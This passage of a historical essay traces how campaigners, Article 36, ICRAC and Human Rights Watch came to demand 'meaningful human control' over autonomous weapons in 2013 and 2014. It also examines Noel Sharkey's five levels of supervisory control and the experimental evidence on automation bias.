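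Before the debate, Goose and Asaro spoke at the coalition's briefings for journalists and diplomats. Article 36 reported that they had highlighted the need for "meaningful human control over the operation of weapon systems" and for human control over each strike. If those were their words, campaigners outside Article 36 were using the phrase within six weeks of the launch, but Article 36 may have paraphrased them in its own vocabulary.

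### The scientists' call

In October, ICRAC gave the campaign some technical authority. Its *Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots* (2013) announced that 272 computer scientists, engineers, roboticists and other specialists had signed a call for a ban. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning, and James Hendler, a former chief scientist in an office of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

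The signatories wanted to prohibit the development and deployment of weapons in which "the decision to apply violent force is made autonomously". They saw no clear scientific evidence that robots could identify targets accurately, understand a situation or judge proportionality, or would be likely to do so in the foreseeable future. They therefore questioned whether robots could meet the law's requirements. Like Heyns, they thought the burden of proof lay with those who wanted the weapons. One signatory, the Edinburgh professor Alan Bundy, was more certain, saying in the press release that autonomous weapons "will violate the Geneva Convention".

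They also warned that nobody knew how weapons controlled by complex algorithms would interact. The machines might start or escalate a conflict that no government intended. Gubrud had made a similar point in 2012. The risk does not depend on poor sensors, since two very accurate robots could still trigger attacks from each other.

The 272 signatures ICRAC collected were stronger evidence of what computers could do in 2013 than of what the law requires. ICRAC counted only people who were willing to sign, so the total doesn't show how many of their colleagues disagreed.

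The call does not contain the words "human control". The scientists who signed it objected to robots that can fire "without a human effectively in the decision loop". In the press release, ICRAC took a weaker position, describing the same weapons as deciding "without any human control". A bored operator who approves whatever the computer suggests has some control, so a ban on weapons without any control would miss him, even though he is not effectively in the loop. The call used "effectively" to rule out such nominal control, and Article 36 had chosen "meaningful" for the same purpose.

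The call may be older than the announcement. The page with its text, Sauer's *The Scientists’ Call* (2012), is dated 11 November 2012. But the page also links to the release of October 2013, so ICRAC must have edited it later, and the date does not show when the wording became final. If the wording does date from 2012, the scientists wrote it before Article 36 published its phrase.

### Three days in Geneva

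On 21 October campaigners spoke at the UN in New York, where France was gathering support for talks in the CCW. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *It's Time for International Talks* quotes Williams as telling governments never to give up "human control of targeting and attack decisions". It also quotes Moyes, who wanted a legal obligation of "meaningful human control of robot weapons".

That day the coalition also set out a principle for the ban treaty it wanted, that any decision to use violence against a person "must always be made by a human being". This covered less than Article 36's demand. Article 36 also wanted human control over attacks that use no force against a person, such as a robot destroying an empty radar station.

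On 13 November, two days before the CCW's annual meeting closed, Goose asked governments to ensure that machines never take over "human control over targeting and attack decisions". He was quoted in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' press release, *Seize the opportunity for action on killer robots* (2013). His own organisation, Human Rights Watch, wrote in a release the same day that states needed to discuss what limits on autonomy would secure "meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions". In a memorandum to delegates of the same date, Human Rights Watch (2013) described the weapons as firing "without meaningful human intervention".

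On 14 November, Human Rights Watch (2013) told the delegates that there should "always be meaningful human control over targeting and kill decisions", and asked for a sixth CCW protocol to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Wareham (2013), speaking next for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, repeated the demand for a ban and expressed concern about weapons that operate "without human supervision", but did not mention human control. The same day, Article 36 (2013) encouraged states to focus on how they would define "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

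The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* (2013) records that on 15 November states adopted a mandate to meet on 13–16 May 2014 and discuss questions related to "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Human Rights Watch had asked for five days instead of three, and states agreed on four. By the coalition's count, 44 countries had now spoken publicly about the weapons, ten more than two days earlier, and the newcomers included Israel and South Korea. The coalition stressed that all 44 had expressed interest and concern. But the mandate committed states only to talk, which a government hoping to buy such weapons could accept as easily as one hoping to ban them. The coalition wanted states to agree in November 2014 to negotiate a treaty.

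In its report on the decision, the coalition wrote that the process should lead to a ban guaranteeing "meaningful human control over targeting decisions" and over violent force. It had not phrased its demand this way in April.

| Date (2013) | Text | Wording | Control over what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, launch release | No human "out-of-the-loop"; "human control" only in Williams's quotation | Targeting and attack decisions (loop); autonomous weapons (Williams) |
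| 23 April | Article 36, launch statement | "Meaningful human control" | Every individual attack |
| 13 November | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, press release | "Human control", in Goose's quotation | Targeting and attack decisions |
| 13 November | Human Rights Watch, press release | "Meaningful human control" | Targeting and attack decisions |
| 14 November | Human Rights Watch, statement to the CCW | "Meaningful human control" | Targeting and kill decisions |
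| 14 November | Wareham, statement for the coalition | Neither; "without human supervision" | Not stated |
| 14 November | Article 36, statement to the CCW | "Meaningful human control" | Individual attacks; also the use of weapons in general |
| 15 November | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, report on the mandate | "Meaningful human control" | Targeting decisions and the use of violent force |

Human Rights Watch had adopted the phrase by 13 November and the coalition by 15 November. The coalition does not seem to have made a formal decision, since it used three different wordings in three days. Wareham worked for Human Rights Watch and coordinated the coalition, so the phrase could have passed from one to the other without a vote. On 13 November, Human Rights Watch's release included "meaningful" and the coalition's did not, which suggests that campaigners did not yet think the adjective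 made much difference.

The sentence of 15 November kept the ban, presenting it as a means to meaningful human control. This gave the coalition a reason for a ban that would still hold if sensors improved, as Article 36 had wanted. It also made it easier for a government to accept the need for human control while opposing a ban. Amnesty International UK published a reaction to the mandate in which Nash said the British government "agrees with us" that weapons must always be under human control, although Britain had opposed a ban in May.

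Other campaigners changed the demand when they took up the phrase. Article 36 wanted human control over individual attacks, while Human Rights Watch and the coalition wanted it over targeting decisions. Human Rights Watch did not explain what counted as a targeting decision, so it could have been asking for more than Article 36 or for less. Suppose an artillery crew fires a sensor-fuzed shell at a field of tanks. The crew may well control the attack, because it chose the field and the moment, but the shell's software picks which tank to hit. If that counts as a targeting decision, no human controls it, and Human Rights Watch was asking for more. But a general who decides in January to target every tank in a province has also made a targeting decision. If control over that decision is enough, Human Rights Watch was asking for less, because nobody would have to review the decision before an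 attack in February.

### What Article 36 asked the delegates to do

Article 36 went to Geneva with a more detailed proposal than the rest of the coalition. Its three-page memorandum, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), suggested that delegates organise their talks around the question of what constitutes "meaningful human control" over individual attacks when armies use autonomous weapons. A later Gizmodo Australia article traces the phrase to this memorandum, although Article 36 had been using it since April.

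Article 36 assumed that no state would defend a weapon that roams at will and kills people without reporting to anyone, and that nobody would call it control to press a button whenever a light comes on. It expected disagreement about the weapons between these extremes. It asked at what point control stops being meaningful, and how far computer programming can count as human control. The group had been less open on the second question in its April paper, where it rejected the idea that setting a mission's parameters was enough.

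It then suggested starting with weapons that armies already own, and returned to the sensor-fuzed shell. Once the shell is fired, the commander can't influence which object it strikes, so human control depends on how engineers programmed the target parameters, how large the search area is and how long the weapon operates by itself.

The parameters describe what Article 36 called "proxy indicators". A shell can detect the heat signature of an engine, for example, but not whether the object is a military objective, and a tractor, a lorry or a school bus may have a similar signature. Article 36 wanted states to explain which indicators they accepted, what else could match them and what research they had done to find out. It asked how a commander could apply the law without knowing what the weapon might hit by mistake, and how a state could review the weapon as Article 36 of Additional Protocol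 I requires. Better indicators would solve only part of the problem, because the same lorry can be a lawful target on one day and a civilian object on another.

Limits on area and time compensate for this. When a weapon operates briefly in a small, fixed area, a commander can find out what else is there, weigh the risk to civilians and call off the attack. Article 36 asked states what limits they already set for missile defences, sentry robots and sensor-fuzed weapons, and how they decided those limits were tight enough. It feared that manufacturers would otherwise promise better sensors and that armies would use those promises to justify letting weapons operate over ever wider areas for longer.

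Article 36 still supported a pre-emptive ban, but the coalition wanted to prohibit all fully autonomous weapons. In the memorandum, Article 36 asked states to decide which autonomous weapons were unacceptable and ban those, and it considered any weapon operating outside meaningful human control unacceptable. Because the phrase determined what the treaty would prohibit, states had to agree on what "meaningful" meant before they could draft the ban. This was a risk for a campaign that wanted a treaty quickly, since a government could delay one by repeatedly asking for a better definition.

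Article 36 also cited a survey of 1,000 Americans by Charli Carpenter of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, in which 55% opposed autonomous weapons. In October the coalition had reported 68% from the same survey because it left out respondents who were unsure. The survey covered only one country, at a time when few people had heard much about the subject.

The memorandum's best idea was to ask about existing weapons. Delegates could argue for years about what a robot might recognise in 2030, but a defence ministry ought to know which targets its own shells can detect. Article 36 asked why anyone should believe a state's assurances about future weapons if it couldn't explain how it kept control over the shells it already had.

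States had at least two ways around this. They could describe whatever they were already doing as meaningful human control, which would make current practice the standard and restrain nobody. They could also plead secrecy, with some justification, because an army that published the exact heat signature its shells target would be telling its enemies how to disguise their tanks.

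## March 2014: Noel Sharkey's levels of supervisory control

Article 36 had asked CCW delegates to say when human control over an attack stops being meaningful. Noel Sharkey, chairman of ICRAC, offered an answer four months later, at an expert meeting that the International Committee of the Red Cross held in Geneva on 26–28 March 2014. He divided the control of weapons into five levels, by how much of the target selection a person does, and said which he would accept.

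Thirteen independent experts and representatives of 21 states attended the meeting, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014). The speakers included Arkin, Asaro and Heyns. Participants had already encountered the phrase "meaningful human control". The ICRC wrote that they recognised the importance of human control over selecting and attacking targets, but were less clear about what would make it meaningful.

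Sharkey thought that the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment" and Lord Astor's promise of human control both left open what the person has to do. His levels use an engineering term, supervisory control, which means that a person directs or monitors a machine that does part of the task itself. Almost every modern weapon fits that description, because a computer program operates between the person and the target, so Sharkey based his levels on what the person does.

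### The five levels and his verdicts

| Level | How the target is chosen | Sharkey's verdict, March 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Acceptable |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses which to attack | Acceptable |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | Could be acceptable with enough time to deliberate |
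| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

Sharkey accepted Levels 1 and 2 provided that somebody had thought enough about the circumstances in which the person decides. In the ICRC's report, he said little about Levels 4 and 5 except that they carried unacceptable risks of mishap. He explained his views more fully in an article published a month before the meeting and in a short guide for CCW states several years after it.

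In *Losing control of our humanity*, Sharkey and Brehm (2014) described "engaged human control" for Level 1. The commander or operator must fully understand the target area at the time of the attack and be able to react to any change since the planning. They must take an active part in the decision, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and what other harm the attack might do, and they must have a quick way to call off the attack. Article 36's list of April 2013 did not include the last two conditions, time and a way to stop the attack. Maya Brehm was a consultant for Article 36, so she may have brought the idea with her, but campaigners from the two groups talked to each other constantly.

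Sharkey and Brehm would accept a choice from a list only if the person met the same conditions and could judge whether any of the suggested targets was lawful. Sharkey later added in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* that a ranked list is particularly risky because a hurried operator tends to choose the top target.

Sharkey's verdict on Level 3, where a human approves the computer's choice, changed twice. In February 2014 he and Brehm called it unacceptable. In March he said it could be acceptable if the human had enough time, and in the guide he called it unacceptable again. He did not explain either change. The March verdict is the easiest to defend, because an operator who studies one suggested target for an hour may well control the attack better than one who picks from a list in ten seconds.

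Sharkey objected to the veto at Level 4 because a few seconds gives the operator no time to doubt the target. He also objected that the attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, although humanitarian law presumes that people and objects are civilian when there is doubt. At Level 5 nobody takes part in choosing the target, and Sharkey and Brehm did not believe that such a weapon could comply with the law.

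### One lorry at all five levels

Suppose an army is looking for a rocket launcher. A drone films a lorry beside a farmhouse, carrying long metal irrigation pipes under a tarpaulin, and software rates it a 90% match for the launcher.

At Level 1, an officer studies the lorry without a suggestion from the computer. She watches the video and asks what else the army knows about the farm. She sees two men carry a pipe into a field and does not order an attack.

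At Level 2, the software shows her four vehicles in the district, with the lorry first. If she gives each the same attention as before, she will notice the pipes. If she is in a hurry, she may assume that at least one of the four must be the launcher and choose the most likely one.

At Level 3, the screen shows only the lorry, and the attack goes ahead only if she approves it. She can still watch the video, but she needs a reason to reject the computer's suggestion, and she may not look for one if its last fifty suggestions were right.

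At Level 4, the software will attack in ten seconds unless she stops it. The men may take longer than that to come out of the house. If she is unsure or on the telephone, the attack goes ahead.

At Level 5, the software attacks, and she finds out afterwards.

The lorry, the camera and the software are the same at every level. The most dangerous change is from approval to veto, because if she hesitates, the software then goes ahead and kills the men at the farm instead of waiting for her approval.

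### Fast and slow reasoning

Sharkey based his verdicts on the distinction between automatic and deliberative reasoning, which Daniel Kahneman made famous as System 1 and System 2 in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Automatic reasoning is fast, and people rely on it to ride a bicycle or play tennis. Deliberative reasoning is slow and takes attention and memory, as when a diplomat weighs a decision. Automatic reasoning starts first, and people can override it by deliberating, but stress or pressure to decide quickly can make this harder.

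In his guide, Sharkey described four features of automatic reasoning that make it dangerous when an operator is choosing targets. It settles on one interpretation and suppresses doubt, so the operator quickly takes an ambiguous figure for a definite enemy. It also invents intentions to connect what the operator sees, so he mistakes people loading muckrakes onto a truck for people loading rifles. It favours whatever a person or computer has just suggested. It also ignores missing evidence, so an operator who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for a fighter without looking around for other explanations, such as a wolf that is after the man's goats.

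At the same meeting, Arkin used similar psychology to argue the opposite, again citing "scenario fulfilment" as a human weakness that robots need not share. Sharkey replied in general terms that a person's failure at a task does not show that a machine would do it better. People may fail because they were given a job that does not suit human psychology, such as watching a screen for hours and then having to object within seconds.

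That is a good argument for designing the job differently, but it does not show which design kills fewer civilians. Slow reasoning is also not always as safe as Sharkey makes it look. An experienced soldier's first impression can be right, and a person with plenty of time may use it to justify a conclusion he has already reached.

### The experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to do nothing because the computer has raised no alarm.

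Sharkey's main evidence against Level 3 came from Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, who worked on an interface for redirecting Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Sharkey wrote that people who had to approve the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong.

Cummings tested a paper version of such an interface on 64 engineering students at the University of Virginia. After about an hour and a half of training, each student decided which missile to send to a newly discovered target, once with the computer's recommendations and once without. The computer ranked three missiles. For half the students its recommendation was wrong, because of intelligence that the program could not take into account. The students decided faster with recommendations (p < 0.001), and they made more mistakes when the recommendation was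 wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). But having recommendations did not significantly change their accuracy (p = 0.222).

This supports Sharkey less than his summary suggests. The students chose a missile for a target that somebody else had already approved, so the trial did not test whether they would notice that a target was a civilian. A ranking of three options is also closer to his Level 2, which he accepted, than to Level 3. And people with wrong advice will usually do worse than people with right advice, so the more important comparison is with people who have no advice. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) made that comparison with pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with a computer's advice did better than those without it when the advice was right, and worse when it was wrong.

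The article Sharkey cited, Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), reports a starker result from Linda Skitka and colleagues in 1999. People monitored simple gauges while doing a tracking task, with advice from a computer. Of 40 people, 39 acted on wrong advice, although they could have checked it against other evidence that contradicted it.

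There is also some evidence about vetoes. Cummings and Mitchell studied people supervising several unmanned aircraft and found signs of automation bias among those whose computer acted unless they objected. Sharkey's example from war was the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 over Iraq in 2003, killing three airmen. Operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision. According to Cummings, they also had confusing and often incorrect displays and too little training, so the case does not show how much of the blame belongs to the ten seconds. (She and Sharkey both put the incidents in 2004, which suggests that he took the example from her.)

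Other experiments make human approval look more promising. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified the target while a pilot controlled firing, much as at Level 3. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task this way than when everything was automated. That supports keeping a person in control of firing, but it does not mean that a pilot would catch a wrongly identified target. Cummings also described a flight simulation in which people who had to justify their decisions followed wrong advice less often and performed better overall. If accountability reduces the bias, an army could make Level 3 safer by requiring operators to explain each approval.

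The most relevant recent evidence is Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Each participant identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less likely than the other participants to follow the algorithm when they should not have, and less likely to reject it when they should have followed it.

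Kahn and colleagues thought military education and experience with AI might explain the difference, but said they could not prove it. The cadets were volunteers taking a survey in May 2025 that took a median of 12 minutes, and no lives depended on their answers. They also gave their own answer before they saw the algorithm's, whereas an officer at Level 3 sees the computer's answer first, which is probably when automation bias is strongest. The experiment therefore shows that the bias varies between groups, and may suggest a remedy, but it does not show that trained officers could safely approve targets from a screen all day. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a set of case studies from a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the design of a cockpit interface contributes to the bias even among highly trained pilots.

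Better software may make operators less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Even so, better software can lead to fewer wrong attacks. If a program picks the wrong target once in a hundred times and the operator approves everything, one attack in a hundred is wrong. If a worse program errs ten times in a hundred and a careful operator catches half of the errors, five are wrong. Somebody who cares only about civilian deaths should prefer the first arrangement, but it shouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks a person must decide, because the operator approves whatever the program picks.

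Cummings did not draw the same conclusions from this research as Sharkey did. In her 2019 essay *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Technology and Society, she complained that activist organisations often made an already emotional debate worse, and suggested that certifying weapons might be an alternative to human control.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Sharkey adapted his levels from research on how people work with machines. The best-known scale in that field is the ten levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out in a 1978 report on undersea vehicles. Sharkey's levels correspond roughly to a version of that scale that other engineers revised in 1998, as follows.

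| Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation | Nearest level in Sharkey's scale |
|---|---|
| 1: the computer gives no help | 1, if the human deliberates |
| 2–3: it offers all the options, or narrows them to a few | 2 |
| 4–5: it suggests one option, or carries it out if the human approves | 3 |
| 6: it gives the human a limited time to veto | 4 |
| 7–10: it acts by itself, and differs only in whether it informs the human | 5 |

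Sharkey kept the numbers running in the same direction. He merged the top four levels because it makes little difference to the person under attack whether the computer reports afterwards. But a report can make a difference to the next person, since a commander who learns of a mistaken strike can stop the weapon before it fires again.

Sharkey's larger change was to Level 1, which requires a person to deliberate before attacking. Sheridan and Verplank's lowest level requires only that the computer does not help. A sentry who shoots at a noise in the dark without deliberating meets their lowest level but not Sharkey's Level 1, so an attack can fall short on Sharkey's scale even when it involves no automation.

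Sharkey's scale also changes what a designer has to justify, because every step away from Level 1 counts as a loss of control. Engineers do not regard any level of automation as best in itself. For the Tomahawk interface, Cummings planned to have the computer work out which missiles could reach a target, which is tedious and follows fixed rules, and to leave the final choice to a person, without a recommendation. That combines Level 7 and Level 1 of the engineers' scale in a single task. Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, argued that describing weapons by his levels makes command more transparent and responsibility clearer.

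It also makes the scale cruder. If an officer chooses the building and a computer chooses the missile, the route and the moment of impact, the scale records only the officer's choice. That is the choice that matters for most legal purposes, but a bad choice of missile can also kill people nearby.

### Which came first, the levels or the phrase

Article 36 published its phrase in April 2013, and the earliest known version of Sharkey's levels is in his February 2014 article with Brehm. In his contribution to the ICRC's report, Sharkey wrote that people need "meaningful control" over weapons and cited Article 36's memorandum of November 2013. The ICRC published that contribution in November 2014. It cites a journal issue dated May–August 2014, so Sharkey may have revised the wording after his talk, but the five levels were already in the February article.

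No version of Sharkey's levels from before April 2013 has been found, and Gubrud's "Principle of Human Control" was a single rule rather than a scale. Article 36 therefore cannot have taken its phrase from Sharkey's levels, although the engineering work behind them is 35 years older than Article 36's paper.

The phrase "meaningful human control" also predates Gubrud's essay of November 2012. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a report for ICRAC, credit Article 36 with putting the idea at the centre of the debate. But in a footnote they cite an earlier use of the phrase in connection with robotic warfare, by Thomas Adams in *Parameters*, the quarterly of the US Army War College, in the winter of 2001–02. At the Geneva meeting, Arkin quoted the same article's prediction that weapons would become too fast, too small and too numerous for humans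 to direct.

### Planning, time and area

Sharkey's levels describe who picks the target, and they leave out much of what Article 36 had asked about in November 2013. A sensor-fuzed shell fired at one field and an aircraft that searches a province for radars for four days both belong at Level 5, because both pick their own targets and the scale doesn't take limits on area and time into account.

His conditions for engaged control partly address this problem, since they require the person to notice changes that happen after the planning. But they are too strict if taken literally. Hardly anyone who fires artillery has "full" awareness of the target area, and if a missile takes an hour to arrive, the street its crew studied may have changed by then.

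A commander's earlier decisions can also matter more than an operator's final approval. Lavender is an Israeli program that helped generate targets in Gaza from databases of suspected fighters. Early reports said operators had only seconds to decide on each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong, and that the program's use reflected how much certainty commanders had agreed to accept. If so, a commander who accepts a lower probability that a man is a fighter exposes more civilians to attack, even if the operators' role stays the same.

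DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, makes a similar criticism of the US Department of Defense, arguing that it should stop judging AI by whether a human is in or on the loop and consider how, and how far, people keep control over the whole process. The criticism is fair for any scale of levels, but control over a whole process is much harder for a reviewer to check than whether an operator must press a button.

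Cummings also thought that a screen can act as a "moral buffer" between people and what they do. By her account, when people in Stanley Milgram's experiments believed they were giving someone electric shocks, 70% refused if they could see the person, but only 35% refused if the person was somewhere else. An officer who picks a target from a thousand miles away may deliberate carefully, as Level 1 requires, and still find it too easy to attack.

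### Missile defence and the later version of the levels

Sharkey's view of Phalanx is hard to reconcile with his levels. He and Brehm admitted that its operators can do little more than switch it on and off, which puts it at Level 4 at best, a level Sharkey called unacceptable. But in a footnote to his Geneva contribution, he wrote that Phalanx and similar guns may be acceptable against military objects, because they repeat a small set of programmed actions in a predictable setting, with little risk to civilians and a person ready to shut them down. He warned against giving them a larger role.

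These reasons are sensible, but they concern what the gun shoots at and where, not who chooses the target. Sharkey needed them because he did not want the result he got from applying his scale to the gun.

Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted the scale to take account of such reasons. They argued that no single standard suits every weapon, and proposed a general rule with exceptions. A person would normally have to choose the target, alone or from a list, as at Levels 1 and 2. States could agree to let a person approve a computer's choice, as at Level 3, if planners had already identified the targets or a person had confirmed that no civilians were in the area. They could also agree to let a person supervise with a veto, as at Level 4, for weapons that defend bases or vehicles with people in them, such as Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome. Weapons that loiter, operate in swarms or learn to make decisions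 would need more human control because they are harder to predict. Full autonomy, Level 5, would remain incompatible with meaningful human control.

This fits existing weapons much better than Sharkey's verdicts do, and it takes planning and location into account again. It would also give diplomats more to argue about, since every government could ask for an exception for a weapon it already owns. Amoroso and Tamburrini's wording for Level 4 is also more favorable to Phalanx than Sharkey's. They dropped the reference to a limited time to veto and wrote that a human "retains the power to override" the program's choices, although a sailor with six seconds has little practical chance to use that power.

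## The first UN expert meeting and its aftermath, May to November 2014

Sharkey presented his five levels again on 13 May 2014, this time to governments, in a debate with Arkin on the opening day of the CCW meeting of experts in Geneva. Delegates from 87 countries discussed autonomous weapons for four days under a French chairman, Ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, by then a coalition of 51 NGOs in 24 countries, sent 40 campaigners and held a side event every day, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014). The coalition wanted a ban, but Wareham also recorded that meaningful human control over targeting and attack decisions had become a central message, "as suggested by Article 36", and many more governments were willing to repeat that message than to support a ban.

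### Article 36's new paper

For the meeting, Article 36 (2014) updated its November 2013 memorandum under the title *Key areas for debate on autonomous weapons systems*. The new paper concentrated on information rather than repeating the earlier list of information, action and accountability. It explained that the people who plan or decide on an attack need information to predict how the weapon will operate and what effects it will have in that attack. If they can't predict this, they can't make the judgements the law requires of them.

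This makes the information requirement easier to apply, because "adequate" information now means enough to make a prediction. A crew firing a sensor-fuzed shell has enough if a recent observer's report lets them predict what the shell will hit. But a commander who knows that one shell in twenty will hit a tractor can predict the harm quite accurately and still not know whether the attack is acceptable. Article 36 asked whether an army could justify using a weapon it knew would misidentify a certain percentage of objects, but did not answer.

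Besides the sensor-fuzed shells it had discussed in November, Article 36 described Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile. Brimstone's radar seeker compares whatever it detects with a target signature in its memory. The missile rejects anything that does not match and keeps searching until it finds a target or destroys itself. Users can program it to start searching only at a certain point, or to accept targets only inside a designated area.

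In Afghanistan these limits were not enough. According to a Peace Research Institute Oslo policy brief that Article 36 cited, the rules of engagement there required a human to monitor each attack until the missile hit. Brimstone's ability to choose its own targets did not suit such a complicated conflict, so the missile's users added ways for a person to oversee the final choice. This is good evidence for Article 36's view that armed forces already have working standards of human control, which they could explain to other states. But a government opposed to a new treaty could cite the same case, since the missile's users made the change without one.

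Article 36 also pointed out that an autonomous weapon need not be a single machine. A computer almost anywhere could receive pictures from a surveillance drone and direct a strike by a weapon somewhere else, with no human involved. An inspector looking for a killer robot might find only an ordinary drone, computer and missile launcher. A duty to control attacks would cover this arrangement more easily than a ban on a type of device.

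Article 36 was willing to accept adjectives other than "meaningful". It listed "significant", "appropriate", "proper" and "necessary" as terms for the same or similar ideas, and invited delegates to reaffirm "meaningful (or sufficient or appropriate) human control". "Appropriate" was the Pentagon's word. Accepting it presumably made it easier for American delegates to join in, but it also helped them to claim that Directive 3000.09 already met the standard. Article 36 limited this concession by insisting that control must be "meaningful not formulaic" and must apply to individual attacks. The directive doesn't require judgement about each attack, so on this point the requirement to control individual attacks mattered more than the adjective.

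Article 36 warned states against thinking of weapons as making legal judgements at all. Its director repeated the warning in the debate on law, after Marco Sassòli, a law professor at the University of Geneva, argued that computers might one day distinguish civilians from combatants. Nash (2014) said in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014* that future weapons might influence how commanders reach legal decisions, but a human must always make them. Article 36 was therefore already using the argument it developed in 2016, that the law binds people and not machines.

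### What the campaigners said in Geneva

The coalition's opening statement used the phrase inconsistently. In *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons meeting of experts*, Wareham (2014) called for a pre-emptive ban to ensure there is "always human control over targeting and attack decisions". A few paragraphs later, she expressed concern about weapons that attack "without meaningful human control" and suggested that delegates examine what "meaningful" control was, before returning to "human control" at the end.

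She probably meant the same thing each time, as the coalition seems to have done in November 2013. But "meaningful" is missing from the sentence that explains the purpose of the ban. An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on would satisfy that sentence's literal wording, and Article 36 had used that example to illustrate control that was not meaningful. In her closing statement on 16 May, Wareham (2014) included "meaningful" both times she mentioned human control.

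Sharkey used the full phrase in the coalition's press release, which the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published as *Time for international action on killer robots* (2014). He said that "for years" campaigners had urged governments never to let machines use force "without meaningful human control". The demand was years old, but campaigners had worded it differently in the Berlin Statement of 2010 and the scientists' call of 2013. Anyone relying on Sharkey's quotation would therefore date ICRAC's use of the phrase too early.

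ICRAC spoke several times during the meeting, and its wording varied. In its opening statement, ICRAC (2014) asked for "meaningful human deliberation and control" over the use of violence. The next day, in the *Technical statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control* (2014), Denise Garcia listed conditions for "meaningful control". They were almost word for word Sharkey and Brehm's conditions for engaged control: full awareness of the target area, active thought with enough time to deliberate, and a way to stop the attack quickly. In February these conditions had described the top level of Sharkey's scale, but ICRAC now presented them as the minimum for control to be "meaningful", the term Article 36 used.

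These conditions are stricter than Article 36's test. A sensor-fuzed shell seems to fail the third condition even if its crew has predicted the result correctly, because nobody can stop it after firing. The same is true of an ordinary artillery shell, which suggests that ICRAC meant the ability to stop firing. ICRAC also repeated Sharkey's exception for Phalanx and similar guns. Matthew Waxman, who spoke on one of the legal panels, warned that meaningful human control could call many existing weapons into doubt. His warning was reasonable if applied to ICRAC's conditions. Article 36 was less open to this criticism because it began by asking how armies control the weapons they already have.

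In its closing statement, ICRAC (2014) proposed that human control, responsibility and dignity could be the basis for a ban, and that clear standards for meaningful human control could help states verify compliance. It did not explain how an inspector would verify what an operator had known and thought about.

Human Rights Watch put a ban first. In *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, Docherty (2014) objected that other legal experts disagreed with those on the panel, and called new law the best solution. In its press release on the last day of the meeting, Human Rights Watch (2014) used "meaningful human control" only to report what governments supported. Its own demand was a new CCW protocol banning the weapons.

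Human Rights Watch's report *Shaking the Foundations* extended the case to policing. It explained that under human rights law, police may kill only if force is necessary to protect life, no milder means would work, and the force is proportionate to the threat. An officer may be able to talk a man into putting down a knife, but a robot probably can't. Article 36's wording doesn't fit policing well, because "attack" is a term from the law of armed conflict, and a robot firing rubber bullets at demonstrators makes no attack in that sense. Human Rights Watch and the coalition preferred control over "targeting and attack decisions", which fits a little better because a robot that picks out a demonstrator to shoot has at least made a targeting decision.

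In *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014*, Laura Boillot (2014) of Article 36 asked for a treaty with a positive obligation to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control, which would "by doing so" prohibit weapons that operate without it. She used "meaningful" every time she made this demand and did not offer delegates the alternative adjectives in Article 36's paper.

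| Date (May 2014) | Statement | Wording | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Wareham, opening for the coalition | "Human control" when calling for the ban; "meaningful" later | Pre-emptive ban |
| 13 | ICRAC, opening | "Meaningful human deliberation and control" | Pre-emptive ban |
| 13 | Boillot, for Article 36 | "Meaningful human control over individual attacks" | Positive obligation, and through it a prohibition |
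| 14 | ICRAC, technical | "Meaningful control" | Human in charge of targeting decisions |
| 16 | Human Rights Watch, press release | "Meaningful human control", as governments' view | Protocol banning the weapons |
| 16 | ICRAC, closing | "Meaningful control" and "meaningful human control" | Pre-emptive ban |
| 16 | Wareham, closing for the coalition | "Meaningful human control" | Formal group of government experts |

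The ban was therefore still the main demand for everyone except Article 36. Twenty Nobel Peace laureates had endorsed it the day before the meeting. In its closing statement, however, the coalition asked states for a smaller step, a formal expert group that would meet for perhaps four weeks a year instead of four days. It mentioned the ban only as something several countries had requested and more would come to support.

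### "Critical functions"

The International Committee of the Red Cross used its own term, "critical functions", which it defined as acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. On 13 May it told delegates that the central issue was the possible absence of human control over these functions. The next day it added that there was no clear line between automated and autonomous weapons, and that delegates would do better to examine the critical functions than to search for one.

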